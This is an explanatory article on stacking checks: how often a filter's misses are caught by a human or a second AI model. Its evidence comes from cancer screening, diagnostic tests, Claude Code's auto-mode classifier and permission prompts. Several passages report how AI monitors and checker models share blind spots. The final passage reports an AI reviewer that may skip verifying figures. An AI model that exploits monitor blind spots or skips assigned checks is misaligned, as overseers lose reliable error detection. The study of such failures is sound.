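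The overlap matters less here than the testers' low sensitivity, because a reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven adds little even when their mistakes are quite different from the filter's. If people like the testers reviewed only the commands that auto mode allowed, they would raise the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Without any overlap between their errors and the filter's, the share would still be only 90.5%.

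The testers may not have recognised the danger in the six commands they blocked. With so few cases, the true blocking rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work, where most prompts are presumably harmless. They are different people in a different setting, but testers who occasionally refused a prompt for no particular reason would produce a rate in the same range.

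Having the testers review only flagged commands would have worked much worse. If auto mode had left the final decision on those commands to them, and they had decided as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands it caught. The pipeline would then have stopped 13.0% of all dangerous commands. Something similar can happen in practice, because the agent sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead after a block. Unlike the testers, that user can at least see that the agent is asking for an exception.

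In this experiment, auto mode removed nothing from the testers' screens, and the testers didn't know its verdicts. The figure of six in 116 therefore measures how far the two checks overlap when they work separately. It doesn't predict how users would behave if they checked commands after auto mode, because they would see far fewer dangerous ones and might assume that the remaining prompts were safe.

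The experiment also shows that a correlation coefficient can make two checks look more independent than they are when their catch rates differ widely. The correlation between auto mode and the testers is only 0.09, compared with 0.31 between Mirai and the radiologists. But when one check catches 89% of positives and the other 14%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.14. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide each correlation by the largest value possible given the two error rates. The correlation is 62% of its maximum for the testers and auto mode, and 40% for the radiologists and Mirai.

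### A repeat test that found no more cancers

When the same check is run twice, both runs will probably miss some of the same errors. Fanshawe and colleagues give the example of a stool test for traces of blood, which doctors in the Oxford area used on patients with symptoms of bowel cancer. Their data cover 1,309 people who took the test twice, ten of whom had cancer.

The first test flagged nine of the ten patients. The second flagged eight of those nine and also missed the tenth, so the two tests together caught 90%, the same as the first alone. Someone who had only the first result and assumed independence would have expected the second test to catch 90% of what the first had missed, for a total of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 99%.

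The whole difference comes from one patient. An independent repeat test would still have missed that person one time in ten, and the confidence interval for the two tests combined runs from 60% to 98%. The results from the 1,299 people without cancer are much stronger evidence of dependence. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of them and the second wrongly flagged 111. If the false alarms had been unrelated, both tests would have flagged about 11 of the same people, but they flagged 63. The second test added 48 false alarms and found no additional cancers.

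Fanshawe and colleagues suggest trying several plausible correlations when nobody has measured the real one. The pair's sensitivity would be 94.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and 92.2% with a correlation of 0.75. They also ask researchers to publish the full cross-table of both tests against the true diagnosis, so others can calculate the dependence between the tests.

### When a second model does the checking

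A company that can't afford enough human reviewers may use a second AI model instead. This works poorly if the models fail on the same cases. Researchers have measured how often that happens, but in different ways.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% expected at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even with no company or design in common. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer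 more than 99% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports newer figures that support this. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

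These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. They aren't values of *b*, which depends on how often the second model fails when the first has. The distinction matters when a checker solves the problem itself and compares answers, because even a checker that gets the problem wrong will flag the error unless the two wrong answers match. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models, the weaker models scored better than they deserved because the marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

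Gorbett and colleagues measured something much closer to *b*. They gave 15 openly available models true and false claims to judge, and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. With the models' written verdicts, adjusted so that no model accepted claims unusually often, pairs accepted an average of 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.3% if their errors had been independent. They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With these, joint misses fell to 9.1%, compared with 5.4% under independence. They fell because the probes were more accurate, while the errors stayed just as correlated.

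For the probes, Gorbett and colleagues also report the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes. This share averaged 39% or 43%, depending on the type of probe, and it equals *b* if the better model is the filter. On average, the second model therefore missed more than half of the first one's errors. All the models were open, and six had step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

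Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a checker from a different developer helps. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, joint misses rose slightly. If the checker is less accurate, that can easily cancel the benefit of its making different errors.

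### What people catch and models miss

People's errors seem to match AI models' errors less closely than the models' errors match each other. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six image generators to each make a fake version of every photograph. Four AI models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 each.

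The four models came from three companies, but all of them missed the same 38.8% of the fake images. Four independent models with the same average accuracy would all have missed 9.9%. The correlation between any two models was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between the people and any one model. On the images that fooled most of the models, the majority human judgement was right about 55% of the time.

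One fake image showed burnt toast next to freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, and one model's explanation cited the natural textures and lighting. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with fresh tomatoes. People and models also had trouble with different subjects. People scored lowest on receipts, at 61%, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% on them.

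But a high value of *b* doesn't prove that the reviewer can recognize the errors the filter missed. Someone who tossed a coin for every image would catch about half of any filter's misses. The participants in this experiment called 36% of the genuine photographs fake, so some of their 55% reflects a general tendency to call pictures fake. The models never rejected a genuine photograph. Placing these participants after the models would catch many more fakes, but it would also mean disbelieving about a third of the people with honest evidence.

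In peer review, humans and AI systems tend to comment on different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared their comments on the same scientific papers. Of the paragraphs that received a comment, only 23% received one from both. The AI systems made most of the comments on experiments, claims and formal mathematics. Human reviewers raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI system raised, on matters such as scope, novelty and motivation. These comments weren't necessarily correct, so the comparison shows a difference in attention more than in accuracy. It does suggest that a human reviewing a paper after an AI system should spend more time on whether the study was worth doing and less on rechecking the equations.

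Radiologists and AI miss many of the same cancers, but each also misses some that the other catches. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those that the human readers missed. The study shows that the AI's misses were not simply a subset of the radiologists', but because the researchers selected cases of disagreement, it doesn't show how many cancers both would miss.

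### Guessing the overlap without a cross-table

Two further studies give figures for this overlap on quite different tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The correlation between people and a model was 0.41, against 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two specially trained models and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 research pitches in management. The models and the panel were both right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the panel on 13, and neither on 20.

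The last column of the table below shows overlap on a scale where 0% means independence and 100% means the largest overlap the totals allow. The last two rows are based on all correct judgements, while the others are based only on positives caught.

| Task | People's success overall | Where the AI succeeded (*a*) | Where the AI failed (*b*) | Share of possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, 864 cancers | 82.9% | 89.7% | 63.2% | 40% |
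| Second-breast cancers, 454 | 53.5% | 75.6% | 20.8% | 61% |
| Dangerous commands, 1,053 | 13.6% | 14.6% | 5.2% | 62% |
| AI oversight, 3,957 items | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 41% |
| Research pitches, 89 | 41.6% | 42.9% | 39.4% | 5% |

The research pitches come very close to independence, so overlap isn't inevitable, though 89 items are too few to rule out a moderate overlap. In the other four rows, the overlap is between 40% and 62% of the maximum. Gorbett and colleagues found averages of 36% and 48% for their pairs of models.

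Someone who knows only the two totals might therefore do better to guess halfway between independence and the maximum. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the same midpoint to represent moderate dependence in its simulations. For Bernstein and colleagues' cancers, the midpoint predicts that flagged-only review would catch 67.8%, and independence predicts 61.5%. The cross-table gives 66.6%. A handful of studies is weak support for a general rule, and the research pitches would be an exception to it. But for a backstop, assuming independence is the more dangerous mistake, because it may overstate how many errors the check will catch.

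All five rows describe people who worked without seeing the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues also had raters choose after seeing up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the items Sonnet had got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and the overlap rose from 41% to about 67% of the maximum. The raters with and without help came from separate studies with no record of random assignment, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

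## Are the errors that get past a filter harder to find?

In four of the five tasks compared above, people did clearly worse on the cases that the AI had got wrong, even though they didn't see its answers. This is most likely because some cases are hard for almost any reader. For example, a 5-millimetre tumour is easier to overlook than a 4-centimetre one. If a filter catches nearly all the large tumours but few of the small ones, most of the tumours left for the human to find will be small.

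A check's measured accuracy changes when the mix of easy and hard cases changes, which medical researchers call the *spectrum effect*. A reviewer's sensitivity therefore depends on the mix of errors they are given, and a filter changes that mix.

### Tests that did well on very sick patients

Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978). They discussed two tests that had raised hopes and then disappointed doctors. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release into the blood, and the other used a dye, nitro-blue tetrazolium, to detect bacterial infection. They argued that studying a broader range of sick and healthy patients might have prevented the early optimism.

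Newman and Kohn (2020) write in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* that tests usually do best on the "sickest of the sick". One of their examples is an ultrasound scan at 13 weeks of pregnancy, in which a missing nasal bone suggests Down syndrome. The bone was missing in 69% of 333 fetuses with Down syndrome, but in only 32% of 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities. Changing only the mix of cases therefore lowers the sign's sensitivity from 69% for Down syndrome alone to 52% for all these abnormalities together.

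Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why the mix of patients matters. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 for diabetes, and every measurement has some error. Someone whose true level is 7.1 can easily measure below the cut-off, while someone at 12 almost never will. A test therefore makes more mistakes when more patients are near the cut-off. A test developed on hospital patients will typically have lower sensitivity in general practice, where the disease is often milder. The effect isn't universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between a disease's prevalence and a test's accuracy.

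*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured the effect in 366 adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before any test results came back, clinicians wrote down how likely a urinary infection seemed. A laboratory then ran a quick dipstick test and a culture, and the culture determined who was infected. The dipstick detected 92% of the infections in patients whom clinicians had thought more likely than not to be infected, and 56% of those in the other patients, although the 56% figure has a wide margin of error.

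Here the clinician's first impression is like a filter, and the dipstick is like the final check. In the notation used earlier, *a* is 92% and *b* is 56%. *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (2019), another chapter by Newman and Kohn, gives two possible explanations. The infections that clinicians suspected may have been more severe, and so easier for any test to detect. Or the clinician and the dipstick may both have been responding to inflammation of the lower urinary tract, which causes pain and puts white blood cells in the urine.

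The figures fit both explanations, but the two have different implications for a pipeline. If the leftover infections are mild, almost any second check will be poor at detecting them. If they merely lack inflammation, a second check that looks for something else could detect them well.

Sound items vary in difficulty too. Among uninfected patients, the dipstick gave a false alarm for 58% of those whom clinicians had suspected of infection, compared with 22% of the rest. A human who reviews only flagged items may likewise find the filter's false alarms unusually hard to dismiss, because they are the sound items that look most like errors.

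### Fifty easy errors and fifty hard ones

Suppose 100 errors enter a pipeline. Half are easy, and the filter and the human each catch 90% of them. The other half are hard, and each check catches 30%. Within each half, the checks are independent. Tested alone on all 100 errors, each check catches 45 easy ones and 15 hard ones, or 60% overall.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors entering the pipeline | 50 | 50 | 100 |
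| Filter catches | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Human would also catch | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Filter misses | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Human would catch among these | 4.5 | 10.5 | 15 |

(The fractions are averages over many such batches.)

Hard errors make up half of those entering the pipeline, but 35 of the 40 that the filter misses. The human catches 15 of those 40, or 37.5%, even though their catch rates for hard and easy errors haven't changed. Passed-only review therefore catches 60 + 15 = 75% of all errors. Each check alone catches 60%, so someone who assumed the two were independent would expect them to catch 1 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 84% together.

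Under flagged-only review, the human sees an easier mix of errors than the pipeline started with, because 45 of the 60 errors the filter caught are easy. The human catches 75% of these 60, so the pipeline catches 45% of all errors. If the filter and the human caught errors independently, the pipeline would be expected to catch 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%.

Both estimates are wrong by nine points, which is the covariance between the two checks. It arises because the overall figures ignore which errors are easy. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) examined how an unmeasured characteristic of this kind creates dependence between two tests. When the characteristic divides cases into two groups, the covariance depends on the product of the two tests' changes in sensitivity from one group to the other. If *p* is the share of errors that are easy:

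c = p × (1 − p) × filter's drop × human's drop = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09

Each "drop" is how much lower a check's sensitivity is on hard errors than on easy ones. Because the drops are multiplied, moderate differences in difficulty matter much less than large ones. If each check caught 75% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones, it would still catch 60% overall, but the covariance would be only 0.0225. Passed-only review would catch about 82%, close to the 84% expected under independence.

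The covariance is zero if either drop is zero. For example, a filter might miss 40% of errors only because its server fails at random. The human would then get the same mix of errors that entered the pipeline, and would catch 60% of what the filter missed.

The mix of easy and hard errors also affects which filter upgrades are worth paying for. Suppose one upgrade lets the filter catch every easy error, while another raises its sensitivity on hard errors from 30% to 40%. Either upgrade raises overall sensitivity from 60% to 65%. With the first, passed-only review catches 75.5% of all errors, barely more than before, because the human already caught most of the easy errors that got through. With the second, it catches 78.5%. A company that compared only the filters' overall sensitivities would rate the two upgrades equally.

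### Testing reviewers on the wrong errors

A company might test its reviewers on a batch of unfiltered AI answers with known errors. In the worked example, the reviewers would find 60% of the errors in this test. They would then find 15 of the 40 errors that get past the filter, rather than the 24 a manager might expect from the test. As a result, 25 errors would reach customers instead of 16, even if the reviewers worked as carefully as they had in the test.

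Errors invented for a test can be even more misleading if they are too obvious. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection from two published reports. The test's sensitivity was 97% in the report that compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% in the report that tested the general population. Similarly, a reviewer who finds nearly every planted error may do much worse on a model's real mistakes.

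The choice of cases can change a filter's measured accuracy just as much. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's auto mode missed 81.0% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Counting only the actions its classifier judged, it missed 70.3%. The miss rate on Anthropic's own set of overeager actions was 17%.

The best test for reviewers who will see only items that passed the filter uses errors the filter missed. Reviewers who will see only flagged items need a test that uses errors the filter caught, because unfiltered errors would make them look worse than they will be on the job.

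### Which cancers does an AI miss?

Breast screening offers some direct evidence about what gets past an AI. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared 15 cancers that an AI had missed with 11 that human readers had missed. Fourteen radiologists described each cancer without knowing which group it came from. The percentages below are shares of their readings.

| | AI missed the cancer | Human missed the cancer | Reported p-value |
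|---|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm | 0.0014 |
| No visible lesion | 29% | 16% | 0.001 |
| Lesion described as calcifications | 18% | 27% | 0.396 |
| Very likely malignant | 19.5% | 32.5% | 0.8 |

The paper concludes that the cancers AI missed were smaller and less often calcified than those humans missed. By its p-values, the difference in size is statistically significant, but the differences in calcified lesions and in how often radiologists thought cancer very likely are not. On a separate question, radiologists reported no calcifications in 41% of readings of the AI's misses and 25% of readings of the human misses, a difference the paper reports as significant.

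The p-values for the radiologists' descriptions are hard to trust, whether or not they are significant. The paper used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired observations, but the two groups contain different cancers. Also, 14 readings of one cancer provide much less information than readings of 14 different cancers. The size difference is more convincing. The lesions that people had missed were more than twice as large, and a single radiologist measured all the lesions without knowing which group each belonged to.

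The way the researchers selected the cancers also limits the comparison. Ten of the 11 human misses came from one centre, in Padua. The sample leaves out cancers that the AI and every reader missed, which are probably the hardest ones a human checking after the AI would face.

To show that an AI leaves behind cancers that are unusually hard to find, researchers need to compare its misses with all cancers, as well as with human misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the 95 cancers averaged 15.7 millimetres. The eight that the AI missed averaged 10.4 millimetres, and the 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16.2. Eight cancers are very few, but the result matches the other study's finding that the AI's misses tend to be small, while people also miss cancers of ordinary size.

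Small cancers are not necessarily hard for a radiologist to find, so it is more useful to look at how often radiologists find the cancers that AI misses. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists had found 63% of the cancers the AI missed and 90% of those it caught. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which covers 143 cancers, the figures were 45% and 82%.

### Hard for the machine, easy for the person

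An error can also be hard for a filter for reasons that don't affect a human. Suppose the human in the worked example instead catches 30% of the errors that are easy for the filter and 90% of those that are hard for it. Each check still catches 60% when tested alone, and the filter still misses 40 errors, but the human now catches 33 of those 40, or 82.5%. Passed-only review therefore catches 93% of all errors, while flagged-only review catches 27%.

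Some of the cancers that AI misses look as though they should be easy for a radiologist to find. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of AI in mammography, describes a study in which the AI missed seven cancers. Three were no larger than 7 millimetres, but three others measured 20 millimetres. Six of the seven appeared as spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from the edge and are a warning sign that radiologists learn to look for.

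In the double-reading cohort, seven of the AI's eight misses appeared as masses and none as an asymmetry, which is a vaguer difference between the two breasts. Four of the 15 cancers that human first readers missed were asymmetries or areas of increased density. The radiologists in the study of 26 cancers agreed more with one another about the AI's misses than about the human ones, and the paper suggests that the AI's misses may be easier for people to interpret.

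The human may also have more information than the filter. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, all the women had already had cancer in one breast. Only the radiologists found the second cancer in 38 women, 68% of whom had kept the first affected breast after surgery. Only the AI found it in 66 others, of whom 41% had kept that breast. One possible explanation is that radiologists compare the left breast with the right, which they can't do after a mastectomy. If so, how hard a cancer was to find depended partly on whether the radiologist could see the other breast.

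This advantage could be larger for a coding agent's user, who knows what they meant to authorise. In most of the auto-mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something in the session as permission for the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The user may know immediately whether the request covered a force-push, while the classifier has to infer it.

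The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, but they weren't working on their own projects. The result therefore doesn't show how many of these commands a project's owner would recognise if they read the prompt carefully.

When a person and a machine examine the same image, the evidence so far suggests that the errors the machine misses will be harder for the person to find. In all three breast-cancer datasets with the counts needed to check this, radiologists did much worse on the cancers that the AI missed. The case for expecting the missed errors to be easier is strongest where the person has relevant information that the machine lacks, and a designer who relies on this should be able to say what that information is.

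### What data would settle it

In a particular pipeline, the errors that get past the filter are harder to find if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them (*b*) than of the errors the filter caught (*a*). A fair test would mix both kinds of error with sound items and hide the filter's verdicts from the reviewer. If the reviewer sees only what the filter passed, a low catch rate could also be due to errors being rare or to the reviewer trusting the filter.

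The researchers also need an independent way to find errors, such as later diagnoses or a much more thorough examination. If they count only errors that the filter or the reviewer found, the reviewer will seem to have caught every error the filter missed.

It takes less work to sort known errors by type and test the filter and the reviewer separately on each type. The 1992 dipstick study similarly recommended reporting accuracy within groups of patients with different symptoms. In the worked example, separate figures for easy and hard errors would give the correct 75%. With real errors, the estimate may still be too high because some errors within a type will be harder than others for both checks to catch.

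Measuring *b* directly takes many errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 40 errors that the filter missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 53%. This excludes the 60% they scored on unfiltered errors, but not 50%. Getting 40 misses takes 100 errors if the filter has 60% sensitivity, and 800 if it has 95%. If 5% of answers are wrong, someone would have to check about 16,000 answers independently to find those 800 errors.

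## Do reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare?

A filter changes both which errors a reviewer sees and how often they see one. In the invented batch, 5% of all answers are wrong, but only about 1% of the answers that pass the filter are wrong. The *prevalence effect* is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare, even if each one is as easy to see as before.

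Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, using a search task that resembled airport baggage screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The effect also occurs in tasks other than searching cluttered pictures. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 13% of targets when most of the comparisons contained one, and 29% when only half did.

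### Three explanations for the misses

One explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching before they have covered the display. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looking for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

People may also want more evidence before they report a target. A smudge that looks suspicious on a list full of cancers may pass for ordinary tissue on a list with almost none. Signal detection theory, the usual way of analysing such tasks, separates this strictness (the *criterion*) from a person's ability to tell targets from other things, written *d′*:

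d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of other items reported)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A stricter criterion lowers both shares and leaves d′ unchanged. Most of the prevalence effect in laboratory searches is a change of this kind, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). A stricter criterion can be reasonable when targets are rare, because most doubtful items are then sound, but it does harm where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

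The last explanation is that after a long run of "no" answers, people may press the "no" key out of habit before they can stop themselves. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 people look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let half of them correct their previous answer. When 50%, 10% and 2% of displays contained a tool, the people who couldn't correct their answers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, while those who could missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before its corrections, the second group had missed almost as many tools as the first, so its members had evidently noticed many of the tools they had just failed to report.

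Habit can't fully explain the effect, because later experiments removed these slips and still found it, as Kunar points out. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that habit explains much in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Approving a stream of short prompts is more like their experiment, in which people answered in under three seconds on average. A delay of a few seconds before an approved command runs might let users catch some of their slips.

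### Fifty cancers in a clinic's routine work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts show the effect in their real work. They chose 50 mammograms with a visible cancer and 50 from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years, and gave each a fictitious name and record. Over nine months, they inserted these cases into the routine screening work of an American hospital, where each was read by one of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case as out of place. The insertions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

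Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. This time they knew they were in a study, and half the cases had cancer.

| | Routine screening, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms isn't. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in routine work. All 15 were visible, since all six readers found seven of them in the study session and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

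The two readings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on it. But a false alarm in the study session had no consequences, which could have made the radiologists more willing to flag a doubtful case. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if half the patients in a clinic had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

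A stricter criterion doesn't seem to account for all the extra misses. d′ was about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic. If the radiologists had only become stricter, a fall in false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised their misses from 12% to about 17%, rather than the observed 30%. Perhaps they also searched less thoroughly. With only 50 normal cases and 50 cancers, though, this calculation is rough, and the clinical miss rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%.

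### A reading list that was half cancers

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined the opposite shift, in which cancer becomes more common among the mammograms being read, as might happen if AI gathered the suspicious ones into one list. The study used old screening mammograms from the Karolinska hospital in Stockholm, of 379 women who had developed cancer within two years and 379 who had not. Three breast radiologists read them, two to a case, and discussed anything either reader had flagged. Six weeks later, they read them all again with an AI's scores and markings on the screen.

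| | Cancers found, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

Nobody told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that a large share did and lowered their threshold without meaning to.

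The original readers were different people, and they could see earlier mammograms and knew about biopsies and symptoms. That information probably helped them avoid false alarms, so prevalence may not explain the whole increase from six to 124. The difference in information can't explain why the study readers found more cancers, since they had less of it. But as in the American study, nobody in the study session had to recall a real patient.

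The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where it had matched an average radiologist's specificity. Alone, it would have flagged 261 of the cancers and only 15 of the healthy women. When the radiologists could see its verdicts, their totals moved part of the way back towards those figures. They withdrew far more flags than they added, and about a third of the flags that individual readers withdrew were on women who had cancer.

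### Reviewers who never learn what they missed

In many laboratory experiments, people learn after every answer whether they were right. Someone approving AI output seldom finds out, and without feedback, rarity can make people more likely to report a doubtful case. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. With feedback, people called fewer of the doubtful dots blue, as the prevalence effect predicts, but without it they called more of them blue. They may have noticed that they were saying "blue" less often and adjusted for it.

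Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found something similar when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, they missed more Ts when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did. A separate group without feedback had no reliable increase in misses but raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite further experiments, on spotting road hazards and diseased blood cells, in which people missed more targets when targets were rare only if they received feedback.

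A lack of feedback probably isn't enough to prevent the effect. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found it, but they had told participants in advance how common the tools would be. The radiologists in the American clinic also knew from their training and experience that few screening mammograms show cancer. Feedback may matter mainly because it teaches people how rare the targets are. A reviewer who knows that a filter has already removed most of the errors can expect few of them without getting any feedback.

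### Rarer errors in one queue, commoner in the other

Under passed-only review, the reviewer of the invented batch reads 950 answers, ten of them wrong. Suppose the reviewer would find five of the ten if errors were common. If rarity lowers their catch rate by the same proportion as in Evans and colleagues' study, where it fell from 88% to 70%, they would find four. This estimate may overstate the effect, because prevalence fell from 50% in the study but falls from 5% here.

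Catching four errors instead of five is a poor result for nearly 16 hours of reading, but it lowers the pipeline's sensitivity only from 90% to 88%, because the filter has already stopped 40 of the 50 errors. A better filter would make errors rarer still, and the reviewer might find an even smaller share of them, but the filter would still be worth having. If it caught 95% of errors, it would beat the original pipeline even if the reviewer found none.

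When reviewers read only flagged answers, 80% of those answers are wrong. Reviewers will probably recognise more of the errors, but they may also reject more of the ten sound answers they are supposed to approve. They would reject about three of the ten at the false-alarm rate of readers who worked without AI in the Swedish study, but probably none at the rate in the original screening.

Many flagged queues contain far fewer than 80% errors, however. Only 17% of the lesions that DERM labelled as cancer at Birmingham were cancers. In Bernstein and colleagues' mammography data, removing three quarters of the images would raise the share with cancer from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Evans and colleagues thought a rise in that share from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to change how radiologists read. If so, radiologists may shift their threshold after a device has removed half the mammograms, as Fan and colleagues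 predicted, but the shift may make little difference in practice.

A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors are common overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of an airport-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. A reviewer who finds many wrong dates in AI-written answers could therefore overlook a rare invented quotation.

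### After fifty permission prompts

In Anthropic's experiment, each tester encountered one dangerous command during a coding session. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in the session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation could cause this decline, since someone who has clicked "approve" 50 times may do it again without reading. The testers could also have learned that danger was rare, because 50 apparently harmless prompts are good evidence that the next one will be harmless too. The experiment can't separate these causes, because a longer session brought both more repetition and more evidence of safety. Separating them would require sessions of equal length with different numbers of dangerous commands. If testers who met a dangerous command every ten prompts stayed alert to the end, rarity would be the better explanation,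 whereas a similar decline would point to habituation.

Also, the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who read least from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

Mammography suggests that rarity can cause readers to miss cancers even without a decline in vigilance. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite research indicating that readers' vigilance may not decline over time in clinical screening. Yet when cancers were rare, the radiologists in the American clinic missed many that they found when cancers were common.

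Neither cause explains why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many may not have recognised the danger, or may have arrived with the habit of approving. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, against 3% of its requests to run a command. This shows that users don't approve everything, but the gap doesn't measure attention, because a plan offers more to disagree with than a command does.

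### An AI reviewer that knows the odds

A model used as the final reviewer may skip checking altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 short financial briefs written by a smaller model, some with one wrong figure planted in them. The reviewer could check any of a brief's nine figures against the companies' published accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of the briefs (27/600) contained an error.

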